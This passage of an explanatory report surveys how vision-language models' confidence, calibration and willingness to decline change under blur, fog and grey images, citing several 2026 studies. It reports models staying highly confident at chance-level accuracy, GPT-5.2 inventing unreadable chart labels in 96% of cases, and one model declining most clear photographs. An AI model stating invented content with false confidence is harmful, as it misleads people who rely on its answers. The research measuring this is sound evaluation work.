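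| 7 billion weights, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Compression barely reduced the small model's accuracy but made its word probabilities much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the uncompressed version, stated confidence was less useful than word probability but had a better ECE (0.011 against 0.053), because it was nearly constant at 90%, which happened to match the model's accuracy.

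Ferdous also set a threshold on word probability that accepted 90% of the undamaged photographs. With the 7-billion-weight version, this threshold let through no errors in any damaged condition. This is encouraging, but each condition had only 100 photographs, and under severe underexposure the threshold accepted 39. Getting all 39 right is compatible with a true error rate of about 7%.

The strongest motion blur left all three versions fairly accurate, so these tests don't show what happens when blur hides the subject almost completely. Fauzan and Surya tested that situation with simulated fog and murky water. In light fog, with visibility of 62.5 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B's letter probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98. When visibility was just under 2 metres, the AUROC was 0.53. Accuracy had fallen to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, yet mean confidence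 was 68 to 84% for four of the five small models tested.

Fog lowers contrast rather than smearing detail, so these figures may not apply to blur. But Fauzan and Surya also tested the same four models on a plain grey image, which is roughly what a photograph becomes under extreme blur. The models had a mean confidence of 69 to 84% on it. A tester can run this check in minutes, and high confidence on a grey image is a clear warning against relying on a model's confidence for heavily blurred images.

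### Declining to answer

A system can also let the model decline to answer. When Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", those four models, whose confidence had barely changed with the fog, chose it for 85 to 97% of the questions at a visibility of 7.8 metres. Without the option, their accuracy at that visibility was 31 to 41%.

How often a model declines depends on the wording, though. Qwen3-VL-2B declined 53% of the questions instead of 85% when the option was "I don't know". The fifth model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, chose the "too unclear" option for 96% of *clear* photographs. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object was a dog, the other four models declined at most 10% of the time at 7.8 metres. As the fog thickened, they came to answer "No" to nearly everything. A tester therefore has to try the exact question and option on sharp photographs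 as well as blurred ones.

Larger models rarely decline unless the prompt encourages it. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made exam-style questions unanswerable by masking, cropping, darkening or blurring the image, or by changing the text. This table gives the share of those questions that each model declined:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt also asks for a confidence score | Prompt asks for a score and warns about wrong answers |
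|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 26.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0% | 8.3% | 22.5% |

The extra caution lowered accuracy on answerable questions, from 68.3% to 60.8% for GPT-5 and from 60.7% to 56.7% for Claude between the first and last columns. The table doesn't separate blur from the other changes. However, Madhusudhan and colleagues found that models tended to decline when evidence was missing and to attempt an answer when it was only degraded, and blur usually degrades evidence before removing it.

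In the most direct recent test of blur, *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single chart labels that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart, then asked models about them. GPT-5.2 invented the unreadable content in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. In one chart, GPT-5.2 read the blurred label "Academic Funding" as "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart. The two models described intact charts almost equally well, so how well a model reads clear images is a poor guide to how it will handle blurred ones.

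These results may not apply to a photograph that is blurred all over, because a model can use the sharp parts of a chart to make a plausible guess. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also no longer their makers' newest models. As of early October 2026, no published test appears to measure how confident the newest commercial models are on blurred photographs or how often they decline to answer.
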